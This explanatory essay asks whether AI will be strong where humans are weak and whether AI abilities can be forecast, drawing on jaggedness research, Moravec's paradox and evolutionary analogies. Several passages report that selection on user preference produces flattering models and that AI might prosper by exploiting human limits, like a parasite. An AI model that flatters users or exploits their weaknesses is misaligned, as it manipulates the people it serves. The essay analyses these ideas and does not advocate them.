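# Will AI be strong where humans are weak, and can its future abilities be forecast?

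## The two claims and what each would mean

A capability profile is a record of how well a system or a population does on each of a set of tasks. For example, nearly every adult can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but very few can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. Since large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, came into wide use, researchers have argued about how the profiles of artificial intelligence (AI) systems relate to the human one, and whether anyone can predict what a future system will be good at.

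Two claims recur in that argument. The first is that AI systems will be strong where humans are weak and weak where humans are strong, because different pressures shape them. A long history of survival and reproduction shaped human minds, while training objectives and a market shape AI systems. The second is that the process producing AI resembles biological evolution so closely that nobody can foresee its particular results. On this view, accidents of history steer those results (contingency), and tiny early differences grow until detailed prediction fails (chaos).

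The two claims conflict more sharply than they seem to, because human strengths and weaknesses are fairly well known. Anyone who says AI will reverse them is in effect forecasting how it will do on each known task, such as well on mental arithmetic and badly on crossing a cluttered room. If the products of evolution really are unforeseeable and AI is one of them, nobody can justify that forecast. An employer who believed in the reversal could keep people on the tasks they do well, give AI the rest, and expect that division to hold for a while, whereas one who believed AI's abilities were unforeseeable would have to test every new system task by task.

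### Four statements that sound alike

The usual word for AI's profile of strengths and weaknesses is "jagged". Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, traces the term to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at the AI company OpenAI. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that AI does some things extremely well by human standards and fails catastrophically at others, whereas in people many abilities improve together from birth to adulthood. Metz gives the example of a software engineer who asked several chatbots whether he should walk or drive to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and was told to walk.

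The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a theoretical basis for the idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because goals and environments are so varied, and there is no neutral way to weight them, they reject a single scale from subhuman through human-level to superhuman. They think AI, with its different architecture and history, is likely to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures few humans would make. They expect people to keep some areas of strength for as long as the architectures differ. Schwitzgebel published a short version of the idea in *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023) and credited it to Chilson. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar opinion from Pachocki, who calls advanced AI an "alien mind"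 that can't be compared with ours on any single scale.

All of this is weaker than the prediction that AI will be strong where humans are weak. A profile can be strange without being the human one turned upside down. At least four statements are in circulation, and writers slide from one to another:

- The AI profile differs from the human profile.
- The AI profile is uneven when measured against the human one. This is jaggedness.
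- The AI profile tends to be high where the human one is low, and low where it is high. This is a complementary profile.
- A human and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. This is human–AI synergy.

The clause "when measured against the human one" matters because people are also better at some tasks than others. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, take the human pattern of peaks and valleys as the baseline. A system counts as smooth if it has the same peaks and valleys, or if it is better than people by the same margin on every task, with the margin measured in units of how much people vary among themselves. A system that scored the same on every task would be jagged in this sense, because its pattern would differ from the human one.

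An invented example with three tasks shows how the two claims differ. The tasks are labeled easy, medium and hard by how often humans succeed at them, which is 90, 50 and 10 percent of attempts.

| | Easy | Middling | Hard | Average | Correlation with humans | Average if each task goes to whoever is better at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 | | |
| System A | 95 | 70 | 40 | 68 | +1.00 | 68 |
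| System B | 20 | 50 | 90 | 53 | −1.00 | 77 |
| System C | 60 | 95 | 60 | 72 | 0 | 82 |

Correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is calculated by taking each party's distance from its own average on each task, multiplying the two distances, adding up the products, and rescaling. Humans score 40 points above their average on the easy task, at their average on the middling one, and 40 below it on the hard one. System C scores about 12 points below its average on both the easy and the hard task, so the products cancel and its correlation with humans is zero. The correlation is just under +1 for A and just above −1 for B (the table rounds). Adding ten points to all of a system's scores would not change its correlation, which depends only on the shape of its profile, not the height. Three tasks are far too few for a real test,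 and the result for real systems can depend on which tasks the tester picks.

Only B has a complementary profile. C is jagged, beating people by wide margins on two tasks and losing badly on the easy one, but knowing where humans are weak would not help anyone guess where C is strong. A finds hard what humans find hard. It can look complementary because its lead over humans is largest where they are weakest, at 5 points on the easy task, 20 on the middling one and 30 on the hard one. That pattern arises partly because a score of 90 leaves little room above it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines artificial superintelligence as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. A system can meet that definition and, like A, still do best and worst on the same tasks as humans.

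### Why a different profile does not guarantee better joint work

The last column of the table shows the best a team could do if each task went to whichever party is better at it. With A, no tasks would go to the humans, so the team would do no better than the machine alone, even though A's profile differs from ours. With B, the team would gain 23 points over the better party alone, and with C it would gain 10. A complementary profile therefore allows synergy, but C's profile also allows some, although it is not complementary.

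Different strengths make it possible for a team to do better, but don't guarantee it. Suppose nobody knows who is good at what, and a coin flip decides who does each task. The team of humans and B then averages 52, slightly worse than B alone. This is a realistic worry because, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the unevenness of current AI is local and opaque, so a system can answer one question correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly with the same confidence. The paper cites a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar.

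Even a good dispatcher needs work that can be divided. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) models a job as a chain of tasks whose output is the product of the results on each task, so a poor result on one spoils the whole job. If the three tasks form such a chain, and success on one does not affect the others, humans alone complete it 4.5 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1) and system B alone 9 percent. Giving each task to the better party raises the success rate to 40.5 percent. But Coey notes that isolating the AI's share of a job takes resources, and that some messy jobs do not divide neatly. If one party must do the whole chain, the highest success rate is 9 percent and B's reversed profile is worth very little.

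Average scores can also hide room for synergy. On the hard task, humans succeed 10 times in a hundred and A succeeds 40 times. If the humans' 10 successes all fall among A's 60 failures, a judge who could recognise the right answer would reach 50, so there would be synergy even though the profiles showed no room for it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) therefore sorts individual test items by who got them right. On most of its datasets, humans solved some items that the AI missed, but the AI solved clearly more that humans missed. People can therefore contribute something, though less than the AI does.

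The word "complementarity" in such titles usually means synergy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as a joint error lower than the error of either party alone. In its model, whether a pair achieves this depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the human's. With little overlap, the pair does better than either party alone at every level of AI ability up to the point where the AI does better unassisted. With more overlap, people start to count the same information twice, mistaking the AI's agreement for independent confirmation, and the range of AI ability in which working together helps shrinks and finally disappears.

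### Natural selection and selection pressures

The claim that no one can foresee AI's abilities relies on a comparison with evolution, so it matters what evolution requires. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited statement of the requirements. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) lists three conditions: individuals in a population vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. The population will change while these conditions hold.

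Lewontin stresses that the conditions can be met by any mechanism of inheritance, including cultural inheritance, and without a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. His simplest example is a test tube of RNA molecules and an enzyme that copies them, with copying errors supplying the variation. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other.

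That added substance is a selection pressure, which is anything that makes some variants persist or be copied more than others. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a chapter in the textbook AI Safety Book, finds all three conditions in AI development. Systems vary because they serve different markets, later systems retain traits of earlier ones through learning or outright copying, and developers and users copy the systems that seem more useful.

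The outcome of selection may still be predictable, at least in part. Lewontin called the logic of natural selection "a powerful predictive system". Someone who knew what was in the test tube could have predicted that resistant molecules would take over, if any arose, though perhaps not which mutation would make them resistant. The three conditions also leave open who or what applies the selection pressure. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from open competition. A dog breeder has a fair idea of the direction in which the dogs will change, without knowing exactly what the next litter will look like.

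### How developers make a language model

Different pressures shape a language model at several stages of training. The first stage is pretraining, in which developers feed a neural network enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these steps, the network can plausibly continue almost any kind of text.

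*2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) lists the training stages that come next. Developers fine-tune the network on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model according to people's judgments of its answers. In 2025 developers added another major stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Karpathy observes that models trained this way begin to break problems into intermediate steps without being told to. The method works best where right and wrong are clear, and Metz reports that it does less for creative writing or philosophy.

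After training, companies release some versions and shelve others, and users stay or leave. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare gradient descent on a single system to the biological development of one organism. They compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban to the forces that decide whether an organism survives and reproduces. They also warn that AI systems adapting to one another could develop in ways that are "fundamentally unpredictable".

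Karpathy's *The space of minds* compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. An animal faces many kinds of task, and failing at any of them can kill it, which favours general competence. A language model is trained to imitate text, rewarded on particular problems, and tested to see which version users prefer, and a failure such as miscounting the letters in a word is not fatal. Karpathy calls this "commercial evolution" and argues that people who understand these pressures well will be better able to predict the features of future systems. The comparison with evolution is therefore used both for and against the claim that future abilities can be forecast. The account also gives a reason to doubt that AI's profile will be the reverse of ours, since the largest share of the training signal comes from imitating humans. Different pressures are a reason to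 expect a different profile, but expecting a reversed one requires a further argument.

### Level and form

A forecast about AI can be about level, meaning how capable systems will be overall, or form, meaning which abilities they will have. Humans and system B are almost equal in level, averaging 50 and 53, but opposite in form. Someone who had correctly forecast B's average would still not know whether to trust B with the easy task.

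*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argued that developers of large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could predict a model's average error in continuing text, but were surprised by its specific capabilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a range of systems and found that the systems differed in overall level but had broadly the same relative strengths and weaknesses. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities. Planning and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, were among the weakest. This pattern would help forecasters if it lasted, but it may only reflect similar training, and a new training stage could change all the systems' profiles together.

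The prediction that AI will be strong where humans are weak is about the shape of its ability profile and implies almost nothing about its overall level. If B scored 15 points lower on every task, its profile would still be complementary. But if a system scored close to 100 on every task, its profile would have hardly any shape, at least until someone devised harder tasks.

Forecasts of the form AI's abilities will take also vary in how specific they are. A coarse forecast gives only a tendency, a negative correlation with the human profile across many tasks, and allows exceptions, while a fine one specifies the task and perhaps the year. A person can consistently accept the coarse forecast and deny that anyone can make the fine ones, just as one might expect resistant molecules to appear in a test tube without knowing which mutation will produce them. But a tendency with many exceptions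 is of limited use to a hospital deciding whether to let a particular system read its scans.

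## The case that AI will be strong where humans are weak

In *Evolving AI*, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman (2015) wrote that evolution is too chaotic for anyone to predict precisely which forms of AI will emerge, but that we can confidently predict "strengths where we have weaknesses, and weaknesses where we have strengths". These claims are consistent because the second is a general forecast, and he rules out only precise ones. His evidence comes from animals. A greylag goose cares for her eggs but will abandon them for a volleyball, and a male jewel beetle will try to mate with the right kind of beer bottle until he dies. Hoffman thinks every intelligence has limits like these, and that AI systems will have their own.

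Thomas Ray, a zoologist who worked on evolution inside computers, reached a similar view by thinking about materials. In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, Ray imagines a world of robots who have never come across carbon-based life. One of them brings in a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water and asks whether anyone could build a computer from it. Ray is sure that none of them would think of neurons, and says that we are just as badly placed to imagine intelligence suited to digital machines. He doubted that such intelligence would evolve, but expected that if it did, it would "complement rather than duplicate our talents and abilities".

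More recent writers start from training instead of materials, but the argument has much the same steps:

1. What a mind is good at depends on what the process that made it rewarded.
2. The processes that made human minds and AI systems rewarded different things.
3. So humans and AI systems have different profiles.
4. So each is strong where the other is weak.

### Why the profiles should differ

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that humans are specialists who adapt very well to tasks that mattered to their survival and poorly to others. On this view, even Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is good at chess only compared with other people. Togelius (2026) adds in *Complementary Intelligence* that we seldom notice our limits because we have spent all of civilisation building a world that suits us.

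Multiplication shows how severe those limits can be. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million very simple operations. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, estimates that a person would need weeks and would almost certainly make mistakes, while a cheap smartphone can do more of these multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime. The task is hard for us because our ancestors never needed to do it, and our brains evolved for other things.

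Karpathy's comparison of animals with language models covers the second step. He says natural selection gave animals a drive to stay alive in a dangerous physical world, fear and anger as ready-made survival rules, curiosity and play, and a great deal of brainpower for tracking friends, rivals and coalitions. In language models, he thinks imitating text produces a "shape shifter" that can take on the style of any part of its training data, reinforcement learning produces a habit of guessing what task the grader has in mind, and testing versions on users produces flattery. He also mentions differences in hardware and learning method, but gives most weight to what each system was optimised for, because that determines where it ends up after a lot of optimisation.

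A machine may learn to do what people do in a different way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to flight, which evolved separately in several lineages using different body structures. An image classifier can label photographs as well as a person can and still fail on a picture that someone has altered too slightly for a human to notice. They cite experiments suggesting that such classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. People also make visual errors, such as those caused by optical illusions, that a machine might not make.

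Togelius finds the same pattern throughout the history of AI. Researchers pick a problem that people are good at, get a computer to solve it, and find that it works differently from a person. Chess programs examine far more positions than human players, who consider a few lines and judge them better. In an experiment by the AI company DeepMind, a neural network trained on each Atari video game for the equivalent of 38 days of play, whereas a person can usually pick one up in under an hour. Togelius says that such a network could no longer play if the colours or a few pixels were then changed.

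### No single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence, as Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, had done earlier in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). Kelly points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it does poorly at other mental tasks. Kelly expects AI to consist of many kinds of "alien intelligence", each better than humans in some respects but none better at everything.

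Togelius compares an intelligence to an arrow, which has a direction as well as a length. Making the arrow longer may do little for tasks that lie in another direction. He says AI surpassed human intelligence long ago and many times, as it did at calculation and factual recall. He also says it never will, because he thinks it extremely unlikely that any machine's arrow will ever point in exactly the same direction as ours.

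In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replies to Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell adds that this does not help the chimpanzees. His reply shows that an AI could have a mix of strengths and weaknesses very unlike ours and still be overwhelmingly superior in practice, though it does not show that AI's mix will be human-like.

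In *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell (2026) of the Santa Fe Institute writes that people who are good at one task are often good at similar ones, but that this is not true of AI. She cites Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 190 regardless of the kiwis' size, but several models did much worse on problems altered in this way. Mitchell attributes such failures to the models learning by passively predicting text, whereas a child has a body, wants things, and keeps intervening in the world to see what happens.

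### From different to reversed

All of this supports the first three steps, but the last step, from different profiles to opposite ones, does not follow from them. Togelius's arrows illustrate why. Each profile can be drawn as an arrow in a space with a hundred dimensions, one for each task, where each coordinate is how far that party scores above or below its own average. The correlation between the two profiles is then the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it is −1 only if they point in exactly opposite directions. Two arrows drawn at random in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their correlation is usually within 0.1 of zero, and is more than 0.2 from zero only about one time in twenty.

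If the pressures on AI had nothing to do with the pressures on our ancestors, we would guess that the correlation between human and AI abilities was near zero, and that AI's strengths would include both things we do well and things we do badly. But training on human writing should raise the correlation. Also, if a system can solve one kiwi problem and fail on a near-copy, as Mitchell observed, then "arithmetic" may be too broad a category to call it strong or weak in. Knowing that people are bad at arithmetic would then be little help in predicting whether AI can do a particular sum.

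The argument therefore needs another premise to explain why the pressures that shape AI would oppose those that shaped us. Kelly offers a possible reason, which is that no mind can be optimal in every dimension and designers face trade-offs. With fixed resources, a system that is excellent at one thing has to be worse at another. But trade-offs imply only that AI will have weaknesses somewhere. AI would be weak where we are strong only if developers devoted their resources to what we do badly. Those resources also aren't fixed, because a company can buy more chips, whereas skull size and food supply limited the growth of brains.

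Competition could also make AI strong where humans are weak. Hoffman describes mimicry, camouflage and parasitism as products of arms races between intelligences with different limits, and a parasite prospers by being good at things its host struggles to detect. If AI systems depended on exploiting human limits, selection would favour those that were good at it. The flattery that Karpathy describes may be a small case of this, since people are poor at resisting praise and companies keep the versions that users like. It is hard to see how the same process would make AI bad at what we do well.

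People could also deliberately build AI that is strong where humans are weak. Togelius wants researchers to stop imitating human abilities and work on what people can't or don't want to do, such as trading in fractions of a millisecond or making sense of Wi-Fi reflections. His reasons are partly moral. People want to matter, and he thinks it could even be immoral to build a machine that does everything we do, only better. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, told the podcast Big Brains that science needs "cognitive aliens". His group trains one model to predict what scientists are likely to discover, and builds others that avoid those predictions and search the gaps people leave. But these are proposals, and both men complain that most of the field is doing the opposite. Evans thinks language models are too human because they perceive only human language. Togelius notes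 that many researchers are trying to give them continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, which people have and the models lack.

### Moravec's paradox

The best candidate for the missing premise comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991) describes how researchers discovered it. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when laboratories attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often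 failed.

Moravec explained the gap by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became efficient at both. We don't notice how good we are at them because other people and most animals are good at them too. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in his view we are not very good at it, but until computers came along we had nothing better to compare ourselves with.

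This is the kind of premise the argument lacks, because long natural selection both makes a skill feel easy to us and sets a standard that engineers find very hard to match. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess and theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. To illustrate the gap in arithmetic, he cites William Shanks, who spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand. Shanks published the result in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits.

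Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill's age can't fully explain how hard it is to reproduce. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, therefore argues that a skill should be hard to reproduce if it is old and getting better at it strongly increased an animal's chances of leaving descendants. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Communication was of little use to an animal whose companions were bad at it, so selection on it stayed weak until human culture began to develop rapidly.

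Erdil also explains that we misjudge difficulty because we call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of the typical one. Strong evolutionary selection removes that kind of gap. A great mathematician may be ten times as productive as an ordinary one, but the efficiency of people's metabolisms varies much less. He therefore forecasts that if people have practised a set of skills equally, machines should first master the ones with the widest gap between the median person and the best. He expected early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, novels and digital art, and parts of senior management, and later automation of the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

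Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned this reasoning into scores for about 19,000 work tasks in a US government database. Language models rated each task on how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how much unspoken know-how the task needs, and how much better the brain's methods are than a neural network's. Management, science and engineering scored as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as least. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index of where language models could save workers time. This agreement is encouraging, but language models helped produce both sets of ratings, so both may reflect the same conventional wisdom about AI. The index also combines the evolutionary idea with others, such as the supply of data, so the agreement may not be due to the evolutionary idea.

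### Speed, memory and copying

Differences in hardware are another reason to expect AI to be strong where humans are weak. A single high-end AI chip has about the same raw processing power as the brain, which Erdil estimates at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, but machines have an advantage in how they can use that power. Many language models can take in 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy, and a search engine indexes billions of pages. Ray (1996) imagined a digital creature that could move to any point on the planet in milliseconds, or be in many places at once.

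AI's most important advantage may be that it can be copied. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while Erdil estimates that the connections in a brain hold about 100 terabytes, more than a hundred thousand times as much. Genes can therefore specify how a brain learns but not what it comes to know, so every child has to start again. A company that has trained a model can copy it onto as many machines as it can afford.

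These advantages make AI strong at exact memory, speed and repetition, where people are weak, but they are no reason to expect AI to be weak where people are strong. Only the evolutionary argument supports that half of the reversal, and Moravec himself did not expect the weakness to last. He thought computer hardware would match even the best-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years, and that from about 2050 robots with human perception and movement and superior reasoning could replace people in every essential task. For him, the paradox described the order in which machines would acquire abilities, not a permanent division of labour.

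### Do researchers notice only the tasks that fit?

A more basic objection is that the pattern may not exist. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he writes that a test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. The difficulty is choosing the sample. Countless tasks are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is, and programmers solve them every day without attracting attention. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or picking hit songs, and few serious researchers work on them. Researchers find the remaining tasks interesting, where people and machines differ.

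To see how strong this effect could be, suppose there are 100 tasks, of which 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people and 25 are easy only for machines. Across all 100, the correlation between human and machine difficulty is zero. If researchers notice every task on which the two differ but only one in five of the rest, the correlation among the tasks they notice is −0.67. If they notice none of the rest, it is −1.

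The blog post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* also attributes the paradox to the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Its author says the two kinds of difficulty are "just not particularly aligned". Even Erdil, who defends the paradox, says they correlate weakly at best. He thinks brains and neural networks work on similar principles, so the two would correlate fairly well if natural selection had not optimized some skills much more than others.

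A comment under the blog post suggests how both sides could be partly right. The gap between what people find easy and what they find very hard is small compared with the full range of possible difficulty. A person can manipulate three symbols in their head but not thirty, while a computer can easily do both. In object recognition, the tasks we find easy and the ones we find hard are both near the top of the scale, and for a long time no machine could do either. Within each kind of task, the problems that are harder for people may also be harder for computers, even though the kinds as a whole look reversed. If that is right, the evidence for reversal consists of a few broad comparisons, such as arithmetic against eyesight, however many individual tasks people list.

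Tests of vision fit this reading. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports that AI systems seem to have mastered complex visual tasks before simple ones. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe an "inverted profile of competence". They gave models 388 visual puzzles of a kind young children can do, such as following a line through a tangle or finding an object's shadow. Adults scored 94.1 percent, and the best model, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 92.8 percent on a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects.

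That contrast is striking, but *BabyVision* uses puzzles chosen because people find them easy, while the college questions were meant to be difficult. Within *BabyVision* there is little sign that the puzzles people find harder are easier for the Gemini model. Among its eight kinds of fine visual discrimination, both did worst at finding two identical items, where people scored 80 percent and the model scored 14.7 percent. The correlation between their scores across all eight kinds is about +0.6, but it is close to zero when this one is left out.

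### Old skills or checkable ones

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs from the 1970s that reasoned about stacking blocks, and such programs broke down outside small worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about real situations takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning can't work without much older abilities and isn't a separate skill. Training on text may be a way around this dependence, since, as Mitchell acknowledges, language captures an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds.

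He suggests that machines do well at tasks where they can get quick and accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each, but no one can quickly tell a machine which of a million legal arguments are good. Vision fits Moravec's argument poorly. It is one of the oldest and most valuable skills, yet machines became dramatically better at recognising objects around 2012, once researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. The main scientific ideas already existed when Moravec published his book.

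AI has since become strong at mathematics, the favourite example of a recent human skill, as Moravec's reasoning suggests it would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and says that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. These results make Togelius's remark in April that few if any truly novel insights came from language models out of date. But they don't show which of the two explanations is right, because mathematics is both a recent human skill and one in which a computer can often check the answer.

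Better evidence would come from tasks where the explanations disagree. Novel-writing and senior management are recent skills in which human talent varies widely, so Erdil expects machines to take over much of them fairly early. But their results are slow and difficult to score, which on Narayanan's account should delay machines. Walking over rough ground is an ancient skill, so on Erdil's account machines should master it late. But a simulator can check millions of times a day whether a robot has fallen over, which on Narayanan's account should speed up learning.

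## The case that AI will resemble humans or surpass them at everything

Some writers expect AI to have much the same strengths and weaknesses as people, because it learns from what people have written. Others expect it to become better than people at everything, which would leave no human strengths for it to complement. System A, in the invented three-task example, fits both descriptions, since it does worse on the tasks that humans do worse on but still beats them on all three. But the two expectations rest on different reasoning, and either could be true without the other.

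### Learning from human writing

In pretraining, a model's score depends on how much probability it gave to the words a person wrote, whether or not they were true. Suppose 70 percent of the people who write about some battle give the right date and 30 percent repeat a popular mistake. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the date in the text. A model that gives 70 percent to the right date and 30 percent to the wrong one has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives 99 percent to the right date and 1 percent to the wrong one has a higher average penalty, 1.39, because its penalty is large whenever the text contains the mistake. Unless the surrounding text shows which writers are reliable, training pushes the model to repeat the mistake about as often as people do.

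To predict dialogue and fiction, a model also has to work out what people with different moods and aims would say next. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published a theory called the *persona selection model*, which compares a language model to an author who can write many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. Anthropic reports that Claude often appears to express frustration when it struggles with a task, although nobody explicitly trained it to. This is better evidence about how models express themselves than about what they can do, since a novelist can write a convincing surgeon without being able to perform surgery.

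Systematic errors of reasoning are more relevant evidence. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied where language models' cognitive biases come from. An example is the framing effect, which leads people to prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two are equally good. The researchers fine-tuned two models with different pretraining, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example answers and on the other's. They repeated every combination three times to allow for chance. They measured 32 biases by comparing the models' responses to a neutral question and to one worded to trigger the bias. Models that shared pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared fine-tuning data.

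That traces the biases to the stage in which models imitate human text, but it doesn't show that the biases match ours. Itzhak and colleagues scored each bias from −1 to +1, with positive scores for the direction expected from people. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to let prior beliefs affect judgments of an argument's validity. The standard fine-tuned versions of T5 and OLMo had both learned from human writing, but T5 scored +0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32.

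Models can also inherit only what people write down. Togelius says language models are good at a task largely to the extent that it can easily be expressed as strings of symbols. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about unspoken know-how, noting that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by reading a guide. Togelius describes human abilities as the product of our whole evolutionary lineage and our whole culture, whereas a model starts as a "blank matrix". Pretraining gives the model much of that culture but none of the evolutionary history. The inheritance argument is therefore a reason to expect models' abilities to overlap with ours in law, history and essay-writing, but it gives little basis for predicting how well they will do at physical skills such as catching a ball.

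If models take their concepts from people, they may be limited to those concepts. *From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls this possibility the "abstraction barrier". It imagines a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science. Such a model would lack calculus and universal gravitation, and the paper considers it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity. Today's models might likewise fail to reach concepts that nobody has thought of yet, in which case they would surpass us only in speed and memory.

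People got from the science of Newton's predecessors to general relativity by forming new concepts from observation and testing them over centuries. If AI can't do that, as this version of the argument claims, then humans have a major strength that AI lacks, and the two profiles differ after all. The same paper mentions a proof, found by AI, that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. A proof can be new even if all its concepts are old, so this one doesn't show that AI can form new concepts, but it suggests that much remains to be discovered without them.

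### How reinforcement learning changes the profile

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have given them. In the battle example, a grader that accepts only the right date would push the probability of the wrong one from 30 percent towards zero. The model can also find methods that no person uses.

Suppose pretraining gives a system success rates of 88, 50 and 12 percent on the easy, middling and hard tasks, close to the human 90, 50 and 10. If developers then train it on the hard task until it succeeds 95 percent of the time, its correlation with humans falls from +1 to about −0.14. Its profile is then neither human-like nor complementary, because it does worst at the middling task. If developers also train it on that task until it succeeds 92 percent of the time, the correlation falls close to −1. The profile is then complementary,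 even though the system still succeeds at the easy task 88 percent of the time, almost as often as people do.

A model's character may also change. A comment on a forum copy of *the persona selection model* proposes a rival account, in which more reinforcement learning distorts the model's existing persona instead of switching it to a new one.

People and AI could also end up with similar strengths and weaknesses because both need feedback to learn. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose members perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists perform badly. One difference between the groups is how quickly and clearly their members learn whether they were right. Reinforcement learning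 also has little feedback to work with in the fields where people get little, so AI could share people's weaknesses there without having copied them.

### The argument for all-round superiority

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is mainly about how evolution might shape AI's goals, but it also claims that AI agents could be more capable than humans at "essentially any task", including tasks that call for creativity or social skills. Hendrycks accepts that people still do many things better, but he expects their victories in thinking to be temporary, like that of John Henry, the steel driver of American legend who beat a steam drill and then died of the effort.

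The basic argument that AI could match any human ability is that brains are physical. According to *From AGI to ASI*, it is a widely accepted conjecture that a computer could simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. If that is true, some program could do whatever a brain does, though nobody has shown that people could find that program or run it in practice.

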